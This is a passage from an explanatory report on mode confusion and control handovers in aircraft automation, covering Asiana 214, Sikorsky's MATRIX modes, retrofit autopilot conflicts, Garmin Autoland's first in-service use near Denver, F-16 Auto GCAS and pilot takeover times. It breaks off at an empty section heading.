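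The results also depend on what the analyst assumes pilots believe. Rushby suggests basing these assumptions on training material and plausible expectations, since nobody can inspect a pilot's beliefs. A search based on wrong assumptions can miss the confusion that pilots actually experience. The description of the machine may also be wrong, and Rushby does not know whether his example accurately represents the real autopilot.

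A search also does not show how often a disagreement will arise or how much harm it will do. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) applied model checking to the specification of a driver-operated system. It found 52 transitions that broke at least one of the paper's rules for clear communication with the driver. Another 23 findings concerned transitions for which the specification allowed more than one behaviour, and these came from three ambiguities. These counts help designers look for faults, but they do not show how many drivers would be confused.

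*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with a simulation of the pilot and aircraft over time, which is a sensible way to address the problem of timing. Trials with pilots are still necessary because the simulation depends on its programmers' assumptions about what a pilot would notice.

Model checking could probably have found the mismatch between what the pilot expected and what the autothrottle did on Asiana flight 214. If the pilot is modeled as believing that the autothrottle always protects the speed, and the machine as no longer doing so in HOLD, the search needs only two inputs to make them disagree, selecting flight level change and pulling the levers to idle. The exception was still in place at the time of the flight, although at least one Asiana instructor already knew about it and KQED reports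 that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem.

### What the display should show

The FAA circular on flight guidance systems sets out how the display should show pilots which modes are active and which are armed to engage next. These annunciations should appear in the pilot's forward view, with active and armed modes in different places and colours, and should include targets such as the selected speed or altitude. The position of a switch is not enough on its own, because the system may have rejected the pilot's selection or changed mode since.

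When an armed mode becomes active, the display should draw attention to the change, for example with a flashing symbol or a box for about 10 seconds. The FAA specifically mentions altitude capture, because the pilot's actions may have different effects during that brief phase. It requires annunciations only for changes that matter to the pilot, not for every internal step.

Several other recommendations match errors in the simulator studies. The display should make it clear when a mode fails to engage or arm. It should also show when the pilot's commands conflict, such as a selected climb with a target altitude below the aircraft, and what the system will do about it. In the MD-88, part of the warning was that the word for the armed mode disappeared. Sarter and Woods concluded from the lost glideslope signal that the absence of an indication is a poor way to alert pilots to a problem.

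Pilots may miss a mode change even when the display follows this advice. The 777's display highlighted the change to HOLD for 10 seconds, the duration the FAA gives as an example, and three pilots missed it. The NTSB said this was "not surprising", because research shows that pilots often miss mode changes, especially unexpected ones. The FAA also acknowledges that annunciations may not attract enough attention during busy periods, and recommends a separate alert where missing a change could be dangerous.

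Pilots tend to report that they monitor modes well. In a survey of 276 pilots at an American airline, published in AeroSafety World (2010), about 62 percent said they made sure that a navigation mode was engaged 86 to 100 percent of the time, the highest range available, and 12 percent said they did so 60 percent of the time or less. These answers are probably a better guide to what pilots intend to do than to how often they look. Even a pilot who always checks after selecting a mode may miss a change that the system makes by itself.

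Asiana wanted the 777 to have an audible warning. The FAA sensibly advises limiting sounds for mode changes to special cases, because pilots would learn to ignore a system that chimed at every change. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) points to a more selective alert that accounts for the aircraft's speed, its height and how quickly its engines can respond. It would warn the pilot that the aircraft was getting too slow and too low, whichever mode the pilot believed it was in.

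## Modes in an added co-pilot system, worked through

Among added co-pilot systems, MATRIX, the autonomy system on Sikorsky's fly-by-wire Black Hawk helicopter, has the fullest public description of what the pilot's controls do in each mode. In 2019, Sikorsky's chief test pilot, Mark Ward, described three modes to the helicopter magazine Vertical. They differ in what the control stick commands.

### One stick, three meanings

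In direct mode, the stick tilts the rotor much as it does in an ordinary Black Hawk, with some automatic damping. Ward called this a service or emergency mode. In rate command with attitude hold, moving the stick sets how fast the helicopter pitches or rolls, and when the pilot lets go, the computer holds the helicopter's current attitude. In full authority mode, the stick sets a target such as an airspeed, altitude or heading. Ward preferred rate command for low, vigorous manoeuvring and full authority for long surveillance flights.

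Suppose the helicopter is flying level at 80 knots, and the pilot pushes the stick forward for two seconds and lets go. Assume that the push commands 5 degrees of pitch per second in rate command, and that in full authority it raises the target airspeed by 10 knots per second. These figures are illustrative.

| Mode | While the pilot pushes | After the pilot lets go |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The rotor tilts forward and the nose drops | The computer damps the motion but holds no attitude or speed |
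| Rate command with attitude hold | The nose drops at 5 degrees per second | The nose stays 10 degrees lower, and the helicopter speeds up and descends |
| Full authority | The target speed rises to 100 knots | The helicopter speeds up to 100 knots and stays there |

Rate command and full authority look much the same at first, because the nose drops and the speed rises in both. Tilting the helicopter 10 degrees further forward adds a little over 3 knots per second, so it takes about six seconds to gain 20 knots. In full authority, the nose would come back up only after that. A pilot flying at 100 feet in the wrong mode may not have that long to notice the mistake.

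With three modes, there are six ways to be wrong about which one is active.

| Pilot believes | Actual mode | What the pilot does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full authority | Rate command | Nudges the stick forward for more speed and lets go | The nose stays down and the helicopter descends |
| Full authority | Direct | Lets go to read a map | Nothing holds the attitude, and the helicopter wanders |
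| Rate command | Full authority | Turns left, then moves the stick right to level the wings | The computer takes this as a new heading and turns back to the right |
| Rate command | Direct | Banks and lets go, expecting the bank to stay constant | The bank drifts |
| Direct | Rate command | Holds the stick forward to keep a higher speed | The nose keeps dropping |
| Direct | Full authority | Moves the stick sharply to avoid an obstacle | The target changes, and the helicopter may respond too gently |

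These results follow from Ward's descriptions, but nobody appears to have published a trial in which pilots made these mistakes with MATRIX. Ward said that changing mode was "simply a button push away", which is convenient but also makes it easy to press the button once too often or not at all.

One accident shows how much the effect of a stick movement can depend on the mode. In August 2017, a Sikorsky S-97A became light on its wheels while taxiing in Florida. The aircraft was a new fly-by-wire prototype, not a retrofit. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, its computers had a ground mode, a flight mode and a temporary blend of the two, which lasted three seconds after the last wheel left the ground. A software change had unintentionally made the stick 2.5 times as sensitive in roll during the blend.

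The pilot corrected a small roll to the left, and the helicopter rolled too far to the right. Each further correction also overshot, and the two rotors struck each other 3.5 seconds after the blend began. A display showing the correct mode would not have helped, because the pilot had no way of knowing what the stick now did in that mode.

### What has changed since 2019

Sikorsky's public descriptions now focus on how many pilots are on board. Lockheed Martin's *Safe, Reliable, and Uninhabited* (2022) describes a pilot turning a cockpit switch from "two" to "zero" before leaving a Black Hawk to fly itself. I-Connect007's *Sikorsky to Demonstrate Flight Autonomy to U.S. Marine Corps* lists assisted handling for two pilots, a virtual co-pilot for one, and autonomous flight with none. Sikorsky delivered a MATRIX-equipped Black Hawk to the US Army in March 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes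 Integration of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026) refers to "manned, optionally piloted and fully autonomous modes".

These labels do not replace the three stick modes. With the switch at "two", the stick could still command a rotor tilt, a rate or a target. Sikorsky does not appear to have published whether the Army's helicopter still has the 2019 modes, or how the cockpit displays them.

The displays may have changed too. Sikorsky's S-76 test helicopter used a tablet and two small control sticks in 2019. AIN's *Sikorsky Looks To Future with Matrix* (2022) reports that Igor Cherepinsky, the director of Sikorsky Innovations, hinted at a one-piece, wrap-around touchscreen for that helicopter. He had also demonstrated voice commands for secondary tasks, such as changing radio frequencies. He had earlier told a reporter that the interface was really hard to get right.

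### Confusions that a retrofit can add

A retrofit can cause further problems because the new system shares the cockpit with equipment designed earlier. There is no published case of any of these confusions causing an accident with an added system, but most have a close parallel elsewhere.

| Possible confusion | Status in added systems | Closest documented evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The old autopilot is still active beneath the new system | Inferred | A Cyclone helicopter crashed in 2020 while its pilots were overriding an engaged flight director |
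| Two mode displays disagree | Inferred | An AW189 helicopter showed its crew incorrect modes in 2021 |
| Old switches no longer match the aircraft's state | Inferred | The FAA warns that a switch's position does not reliably show the active mode |
| Goals on a tablet hide the modes used to reach them | Goal-based control is documented; the confusion is inferred | A MATRIX test pilot was surprised by the response to his first take-off command |
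| Only some aircraft in a fleet have the system | Plans for large retrofits are documented; the confusion is inferred | The declutching buttons on BAe ATPs worked differently after a modification |

A Sikorsky test pilot, writing in Rotor & Wing's *Matrix*, describes autonomy as a layer above the flight director, which sits above the autopilot and the stability augmentation. This arrangement is safe if the lower layers only carry out commands from above, but it becomes dangerous when one of them, such as the old autopilot, is still tracking its own target.

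On 29 April 2020, a Canadian CH-148 Cyclone crashed while returning to its frigate in the Ionian Sea, killing all six people on board. The pilots had flown a tight turn by hand while the flight director was still engaged to hold airspeed. According to the Government of Canada's *CH148822 Cyclone* (2021), the fly-by-wire software built up a nose-down bias during the override, until pulling back on the stick could no longer raise the nose. The pilots could have recovered only by switching off the flight director mode.

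The manufacturer, the operators and the airworthiness authorities had not known about the bias. Wings Magazine reports that nobody had tested a prolonged override because the designers never intended pilots to do it, although pilots sometimes did. According to Global News, the manuals did not explicitly tell pilots to switch off the flight director before overriding. The Cyclone's automation came from the factory, but in a retrofit the old autopilot and the new system may come from different companies, which makes it easier for a combination like this to go untested.

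**Two displays.** A modified Caravan could have the old autopilot's panel and a new tablet, each showing only its own modes. Retrofits also tend to add more than one screen. In Merlin's 2023 tests in Alaska, the Caravan had one tablet for controlling the system and another for a radio transcript, according to Merlin's *BAA Call 003 Final Report* (2023). Pilots planned the route in a separate app and uploaded it. A pilot who changed the plan but forgot to upload it would see one route in the app while the system flew another.

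DARPA (2018) wanted its programme to integrate "all the circuit breakers and switches and instruments" in the Black Hawk. If a computer changes a setting electronically, the original switch may stay where the pilot left it. A pilot who takes over could then read the wrong setting from the switch, or move it and get no response. Aurora's robot arm had an advantage here because it physically moved the switches.

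**Goals on a tablet.** The Sikorsky test pilot describes giving MATRIX a destination and a task instead of individual waypoints. This makes the system easy to learn. Lockheed Martin's *US Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025) describes an untrained soldier commanding a medical evacuation from inside the helicopter. But a safety pilot needs to know more than the destination, such as whether a descending aircraft will level off or continue to a landing.

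Merlin's system distinguished between a mission, which was a series of waypoints, and an assignment, which changed the mission in flight. Once Merlin made heading assignments available, the crews used them an average of 14 times per flight, mostly to avoid clouds. Each one took the aircraft off its planned route, so the pilot had to remember that it was no longer following the waypoints.

The software also listened to the radio and could act on some controller instructions without the pilot entering them. Over 12 flights, controllers gave 37 instructions that required a change, such as a new heading or altitude. The tablet showed commands in pop-up notifications, but a pilot looking outside could miss a change triggered by a controller's instruction.

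**Mixed fleets.** The US Army envisions a common autonomy kit for hundreds of Black Hawks, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Army Receives DARPA's Optionally Piloted H-60Mx Black Hawk* (2026). Modifying them all would take years, and Sikorsky is not the only supplier. In *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance*, Ryan (2026) reports on flights in Tennessee with a system from Near Earth Autonomy. Pilots who move between these helicopters may find it dangerous to let go of the stick in one after doing so safely in another.

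### Eight states and three sensations

If an aircraft keeps its old autopilot after a retrofit, the new system can be on or off, the old autopilot can be on or off, and the pilot can be holding the stick or not, which gives eight possible states.

We assume that the new system gives way when the pilot moves the stick and resumes when the pilot lets go. *What is it like to fly a helicopter with a tablet?* (Adams, 2019) describes Sikorsky's S-76 behaving this way in 2019. We also assume that the old autopilot resists the pilot's force without disconnecting, and that the new system's disengage button has no effect on it. The aircraft is in smooth, level cruise, and both systems have the same target altitude and heading.

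| New system | Old autopilot | Stick | What the pilot notices | What the next action does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Released | Level flight | Disengaging the new system leaves nothing flying the aircraft |
| On | On | Released | Level flight | Disengaging the new system leaves the old autopilot flying |
| Off | On | Released | Level flight | Pressing the new system's disengage button changes nothing |
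| Off | Off | Released | Level flight, then a slow drift | Pressing the new system's disengage button changes nothing |
| On | Off | Held | A free stick | Letting go returns control to the new system |
| On | On | Held | A stiff stick | Letting go returns control to both systems |
| Off | On | Held | A stiff stick | Letting go returns control to the old autopilot |
| Off | Off | Held | A free stick | Letting go leaves nothing flying the aircraft |

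Without a display, the pilot has only three sensations to go by: level flight, a free stick and a stiff stick. A free stick, for example, could mean that the new system is waiting to resume or that nothing will fly the aircraft when the pilot lets go.

Adding a display that shows whether the new system is on lets a pilot who is holding the stick identify all four possible states. The stiffness of the stick indicates whether the old autopilot is on. But when the pilot has released the stick and the new system is on, the pilot can't tell whether the old autopilot is also on. The pilot would spend most of the flight in this situation, and wrongly believing that the old autopilot is on, or that it is off, could be dangerous.

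Suppose the pilot believes only the new system is on, but the old autopilot is on as well. The pilot sees another aircraft, disengages the new system and pulls up. The old autopilot resists and may trim against the pull, as the Saab 2000's autopilot did over Shetland. In the opposite case, the pilot believes the old autopilot is on as a backup, but it is off. The pilot disengages the new system and turns to the radio while nothing is flying the aircraft.

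When the pilot of the real S-76 let go of the stick, the aircraft could either continue its programmed mission or hold its latest heading and attitude. Adams does not explain what determined the choice. A pilot who had just turned away from a mast would feel the same free stick in both cases, but continuing the mission might take the aircraft back towards the mast.

A remote pilot could add another hidden state in a fly-by-wire aircraft. A patent application reproduced by USPTO.report describes a ground station sending commands to the rotor in place of those from the pilot's stick. A pilot on board could then be holding a stick that had no control over the rotor, though it might feel normal.

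### Which remedies help most

Locking out the old autopilot whenever the new system is on is probably the best single remedy. It removes the two states in which both are on, so "on" has only one meaning. It also works when nobody is looking at a display. Removing the old autopilot would be simpler, but a pilot flying alone would then have no backup autopilot if the new system failed.

A better compromise is to keep the old autopilot, allow only it or the new co-pilot to engage at a time, and have one button that disconnects whichever is on. Crews would need to test this lockout before flight, because if it failed unnoticed, both systems could again be on without the crew knowing. Replacing the old controls, as Skyryse does, avoids conflicts with them, but pilots could still confuse the new system's own modes.

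One combined display could distinguish all eight states and show what will happen when the pilot lets go, but it needs accurate information. The AAIB (2022) found that a flaw in the autopilot software had made an AW189 search-and-rescue helicopter pitch unexpectedly and had caused its displays to show the crew incorrect modes. Even an accurate display helps only if pilots read it in time, and three pilots on Asiana flight 214 did not.

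Cutting the number of stick modes from three to two reduces the ways a pilot can be wrong about the active mode from six to two. On MATRIX, direct mode would be the easiest to take off the ordinary button, since it is mainly for servicing and emergencies. A guarded switch could select it instead. But if the system could also enter direct mode automatically after a failure, the pilot would still need a clear warning and some practice flying in it.

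Spoken announcements can reach a pilot who is looking outside, but the pilot already hears a lot of radio speech. Merlin's software detected 4,102 radio utterances over 12 flights in Alaska, about 340 per flight. Flights with the system on averaged almost four hours, so this is roughly three utterances every two minutes. Announcing every heading change would add to that speech. Spoken announcements are better reserved for changes of authority that the pilot did not command, such as the old autopilot taking over.

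The Canadian investigators recommended changing the Cyclone's software and improving its mode annunciations. The combination is sensible because the software change protects pilots who miss an annunciation.

### What the accident records show

Public accident records do not appear to include an accident involving an added system from Merlin, Reliable, Xwing or Skyryse, although a full database search might find a minor one. The OECD's AI incident monitor includes Merlin's Caravan flights in Rhode Island, but the OECD's *AI Systems Tested for Autonomous Aircraft Piloting in the US* (2026) describes a demonstration that raised potential safety concerns, not an accident.

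The closest accidents involve new designs, such as the S-97A. In June 2019, an uncrewed Aurora prototype was landing automatically in Virginia when vibration triggered its ground-sensing logic. Another NTSB *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes how the autopilot switched to ground mode in the air and cut the motors to idle, and the aircraft fell onto the runway. An added system that both taxis and flies also has to detect when the aircraft is on the ground, so it could fail in the same way.

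An accident-free record is weak evidence of safety after so few flight hours. If accidents happen at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>. This falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* hours without an accident, the highest reasonably plausible rate is about 3/*n*.

Sikorsky's optionally piloted Black Hawk had flown more than 700 hours autonomously by August 2025, according to Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps* (2025). Even if mode confusion caused no accidents in those hours, the true rate could be as high as about one every 230 hours. If the true rate were one every 10,000 hours, there would be a 93 percent chance of seeing none in 700 hours. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without such an accident.

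These hours also differ from ordinary service because test pilots know the system well. They often have engineers on board or watching from the ground, while a lone cargo pilot at night would have less help.

Accident records also miss many cases of confusion. Pilots who notice the wrong mode and correct it within a few seconds may not have to report it. The AW189 had pitched unexpectedly on an earlier flight, but the crew reported the problem to the operator only after reproducing it. Even after a crash, investigators may be unable to establish what the pilot did. The NTSB could not determine the pilot's actions in a 2020 Robinson R66 crash because the helicopter had no crash-resistant cockpit camera.

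Merlin's Alaska flights are more informative, although the data come from the company. In 66 hours with the system on, the crews attempted 41 take-offs and 41 landings. On one take-off attempt, the navigation unit had not aligned properly and gave the wrong heading, so the crew left the runway and tried again later. Safety pilots took over two landings in strong crosswinds, one of them at 10 feet above the ground. None of these events led to an accident.

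Merlin also filmed the cockpit from three angles, recorded the crew's conversations and interviewed the pilots. It concluded that the system reduced their workload and that parts of the interface could be better, but did not identify those parts in its summary of the findings. The recordings could show whether a pilot ever misunderstood what the system was doing, which the take-off and landing totals cannot.

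## When the system takes control or hands it back

The system can start a transfer of control itself. It can take over from a pilot who has passed out, or a fault can make it disengage and leave the flying to a pilot who was looking at a map. Merlin and Reliable have published almost nothing about such transfers, but two systems in service show how an automatic takeover can work.

### Garmin Autoland

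Garmin's Autoland system lands an aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. The FAA first approved it in 2020, for a single-engine turboprop. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it, and Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted one recorded use in a real emergency.

Most of the approved models come with Autoland from the factory, but the Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, can also be retrofitted with it. Garmin (2023) announced the retrofit for the King Air 200 series, and AIN (2025) reported that the FAA had approved it for some of the 300 series. The airframe can be decades old, but it must have Garmin's G1000 NXi displays and autopilot. This requirement avoids some of the confusion that a retrofit can cause, because one company designed the autopilot, displays and landing system to work together.

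A passenger or pilot can start Autoland by lifting a clear guard and pressing a red button. Autoland can also start by itself. King Air Magazine gives the King Air's timings for pilot inactivity and loss of cabin pressure, and the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes the response to erratic flying.

| Trigger | What happens first | When Autoland starts |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot touches no Garmin control for 20 minutes | A message appears, then turns amber with a chime a minute later | After another 30 seconds, with a red message and a second chime |
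| The cabin loses pressure above 20,000 feet | The autopilot turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet | After a minute at 15,000 feet with no action from the crew |
| The aircraft flies erratically | The autopilot steadies it and prompts the pilot to respond | If the pilot does not respond |

The delay before Autoland takes control varies between aircraft. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a British safety notice, gives a delay of two minutes after an automatic activation and up to 10 seconds after a button press. The pilot can cancel at any time by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the yoke or the autopilot key on the panel once. A message then confirms the cancellation, and the screen shows passengers how to restart Autoland in case someone cancelled it by accident.

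Once Autoland has control, it broadcasts a mayday call and normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other traffic. It selects an airport within 200 nautical miles, flies a satellite-guided approach, lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines.

Autoland cannot detect or avoid other aircraft. It also cannot go around, so it would land even if a truck drove onto the runway. These limits are reasonable when the aircraft would otherwise have nobody flying it, but they are much harder to accept when a capable pilot is at the controls, as happened the first time Autoland landed an aircraft in an emergency.

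### The King Air near Denver

On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet. The aircraft was built in 1984 and had been retrofitted with Autoland in February 2025. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots put on oxygen masks at once. The emergency descent and then Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft flew itself to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

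King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes the operator as explaining that the pilots were never incapacitated, although the automated radio calls announced that they were. According to the operator, they left Autoland engaged because they were in cloud and icing over mountains, did not know why the aircraft had lost cabin pressure, and could use the system only as a "binary (all-or-nothing) function". The operator said they monitored it and were ready to take over.

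The FAA confirmed the landing, the activation and the number of people on board, but not the pilots' condition. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* also quotes the NTSB, which was still collecting information to decide whether to investigate. Neither agency appears to have published any findings since. The claim that the pilots were conscious therefore comes mainly from their employer, but a recording supports it. Niles's *New Recordings Include King Air Autoland Pilot Transmissions* reports that a pilot flying nearby recorded what appears to be one of the crew talking on the emergency frequency.

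The recording also shows that the crew could not change to the controllers' frequency unless they cancelled Autoland. Garmin had designed the touchscreen for passengers and had deliberately kept them away from the flight controls and the disconnect button. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current, an aviation news service, that "we're learning from this event."

The approved flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The FAA says partially incapacitated pilots may use it, and American rules let the pilot in command break any rule to the extent an emergency requires. The crew's decision was probably within those rules. There was also a medical argument for it, since a pilot who has just been short of oxygen may feel fine while thinking badly.

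A stronger argument against treating the event as a model for ordinary use is that the system's standards were set for emergencies. Airliners' automatic landing systems need double or triple redundancy, but Garmin persuaded regulators to relax some of the standards because a flight without a working pilot would probably crash. Suppose, for illustration, that an emergency landing system fails once in 1,000 landings. For an aircraft that would otherwise crash, it cuts the risk by a factor of 1,000. But if a fit crew would crash once in 100,000 landings in the same conditions, leaving the system on makes a crash 100 times as likely.

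The flight manual did not give the crew the information they needed to make that comparison. It describes Autoland only at a high level and does not mention that the system cannot go around. The Air Current adds that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame for a crash, whether or not they had enough information to supervise the system.

Reliable's added system is for normal flights, so the company cannot use Garmin's argument. Brandon Suarez, a Reliable vice president, says the system is designed to meet or exceed both the safety rules for small aircraft and the existing standards for automatic landing. He also says the company spends much of its time on the interface that will let a pilot understand and change the aircraft's state. The King Air example suggests that one requirement for this interface is to let a pilot use the radio without switching off the system flying the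 aircraft.

### Auto GCAS: waiting until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an F-16 fighter for a few seconds to stop it from hitting the ground. F-16 pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

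The system repeatedly uses the aircraft's position and performance to predict the path it would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain ahead. Just before it would be too late to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 650 feet per second, or about 385 knots, so it is losing 325 feet of height each second. If rolling level takes 1.5 seconds, the aircraft loses about 490 feet before the pull begins. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path upwards, after subtracting gravity. The radius of the curve is the speed squared divided by that acceleration:

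650² ÷ (4 × 32) ≈ 3,300 feet

The height lost in the curve is the radius multiplied by (1 − cos 30°), or about 440 feet. The whole recovery needs about 930 feet, plus a safety margin. These figures are illustrative, and a real calculation has to allow for many other factors, including rising ground.

If the system acted five seconds earlier, it would take control about 1,600 feet higher, at around 2,550 feet. A pilot attacking a ground target might intend to pull out at 2,000 feet, so the system would interrupt a dive that was going to plan. Engineers call such interruptions nuisance activations, and pilots who experience many of them may switch the system off. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a nuisance-free intervention is "timely and aggressive". Waiting until the last moment also helps to determine whether the system should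 take over, because by then a conscious pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements for the system under headings including "Do No Harm" and "Do Not Interfere". The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery, start one manually, choose the level of protection and turn the system off. On the F-16, a paddle switch on the control stick interrupts the recovery. The system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. It must also tell the pilot when a recovery begins and ends.

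Lockheed Martin publishes the highest count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved since late 2014. The AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, so they probably differ because they were written at different times, and the true total may now be higher. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these fatal crashes. AFRL helped develop the system, but the saves are persuasive because they include a student who lost consciousness while his aircraft headed for the ground. The US Navy will install the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

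This design would not work unchanged on a Caravan. If it climbs at 800 feet per minute at 155 knots, a Caravan covers more than three nautical miles in the 75 seconds it needs to gain 1,000 feet. A climb over a ridge would have to start while the pilot still had plenty of time to turn away. The last-moment manoeuvre would often have to be a turn, which requires good data on the terrain to both sides as well as ahead. This matters for Reliable's idea of a backup safety pilot.

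### Takeover time

Autoland has nobody to hand control back to, so if it loses its satellite signal, it keeps flying straight and does not try to land until the signal returns. A retrofit system with a pilot on board can hand control back, but the pilot may not be ready to take over.

The interval between the first sign of trouble and the pilot's effective response is usually called takeover time, even when the system starts the transfer. It has four parts.

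- **Noticing:** The pilot hears the alarm, sees the message or feels the aircraft move.
- **Understanding:** The pilot works out what the aircraft is doing and what the system has stopped controlling.
- **Deciding:** The pilot chooses between continuing the landing, going around and some other response.
- **Acting:** The pilot reaches the controls and moves them far enough to change the flight path.

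A loud alarm shortens only the time a crew takes to notice that the autopilot has disconnected, not the time they need to understand what the aircraft is doing. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected with a warning. The crew noticed immediately, but the pilot flying raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, found that the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

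Certification tests of autopilot faults use much shorter times. FAA test guidance defines a recognition point, when an ordinary pilot should notice that something is wrong. The test pilot then waits three seconds before starting the recovery in climb, cruise or descent, and one second while manoeuvring or on approach. The shorter delay is based on the assumption that a pilot near the ground is paying close attention and has hands on or near the controls. This is often true with an ordinary autopilot, but doubtful for a pilot who has watched an added system land hundreds of times.

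The three-second and one-second delays also start at recognition, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a fault. In the 737 simulator trials by Sarter and Woods, some pilots took several minutes to notice that the glideslope signal had disappeared. Beringer and Harris (1999) exposed general aviation pilots to unexpected autopilot failures in a light-aircraft simulator and found that some failures took longer to diagnose and correct than the certification guidance assumed.

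Surprise affects the quality of a pilot's response as well as its speed. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots handled stalls, wind shear and engine failures well when these were presented as they are in training. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied more from pilot to pilot. A test pilot who knows that a fault is coming, and counts to three before responding, is closer to the pilots facing familiar events than to those taken by surprise.

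Research on cars gives some idea of how much takeover times vary. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take control from an automated car when there was no emergency, and their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. These drivers were not trained like pilots and had no reason to hurry, so the longest times are a poor prediction for a cockpit. They are still a good reason to design for slow responses as well as average ones.

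### A hand-back close to the ground

Suppose an added system is landing a Caravan at 90 knots on a normal 3-degree path, descending at about 8 feet per second. A servo fault pushes the nose down. The system detects the fault, sounds an alarm and disengages, but leaves the aircraft trimmed nose-down, and the aircraft accelerates towards the ground at 0.1 g.

If the pilot takes *t* seconds to act, the aircraft loses 8*t* + 1.6*t*² feet in that time. If the pilot then pulls hard enough to accelerate the aircraft upwards at 0.3 g, stopping the descent takes another (8 + 3.2*t*)² ÷ 19.2 feet. The calculation ignores changes in airspeed and the time the elevator takes to have an effect.

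| Time before the pilot acts | Descent rate by then | Total height lost before the aircraft levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 11 feet per second | 16 feet |
| 3 seconds | 18 feet per second | 55 feet |
| 5 seconds | 24 feet per second | 110 feet |
| 8 seconds | 34 feet per second | 225 feet |

A pilot with a hand on the wheel might respond in one second. A pilot with both hands in their lap might need five: one to notice the alarm, two to understand it, one to decide, and one to reach the wheel and pull. On these assumptions, the longest survivable delay is 7.4 seconds from 200 feet, 4.7 seconds from 100 feet and 2.8 seconds from 50 feet, so a five-second delay is survivable from 200 feet but not from 100.

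Asking the pilot to keep a hand on the wheel below 500 feet would help and takes almost no effort. But below about 100 feet, an added system cannot safely depend on the pilot to take over quickly. It needs enough redundancy that, after a first fault, it can either finish the landing or fly its own go-around and hand over at a safe height. When it can predict that it is approaching a limit, it should give the same early warning that the FAA wants from autopilots.

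### What monitoring does to the pilot

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to do the rest, monitor the machine, and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they don't use. The failures they have to handle are also likely to be harder than the routine work the machine does.

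Bainbridge distinguished losing skill over months from losing track of the present situation. Operators who control a process by hand build up a picture of what it is doing and act on that picture. She noted that some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A pilot who receives control at 200 feet has no time to do this. Even a highly skilled pilot may not know how much power the engine was producing, how strong the crosswind was, or how much the system had been correcting to keep the aircraft on the runway centreline.

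Later tests on pilots support most of the argument, but their results differ somewhat on which skills fade. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a 747 simulator. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning held up fairly well, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a hand-flown approach and found that those with less recent practice flew less precisely.

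Both results can hold if hand-flying becomes less accurate but stays safe in ordinary conditions. In that case, awareness and diagnosis are the bigger worry for an added system, because a pilot needs them in the first seconds after a hand-back. The studies tested airline pilots who still made many of their take-offs and landings by hand, so the results may understate the skill loss among pilots who rarely do.

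The concern also applies to light aircraft. In November 2026, an American safety committee warned that relying too much on autopilots and losing hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). The warning is a judgement about causes and does not measure how much skill pilots have lost.

Practice in flying by hand is the obvious remedy, but it means turning off an autopilot designed to stay on from taxi to rollout. A cargo airline could require its pilots to land by hand a certain number of times each month so that they stay able to take over, but it would lose some of the system's safety benefit, at least on those flights. Simulator sessions with unexpected hand-backs would avoid that loss and let pilots practice understanding the situation and deciding what to do, as well as flying. Bainbridge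 similarly argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in training.

### Who should have the final say

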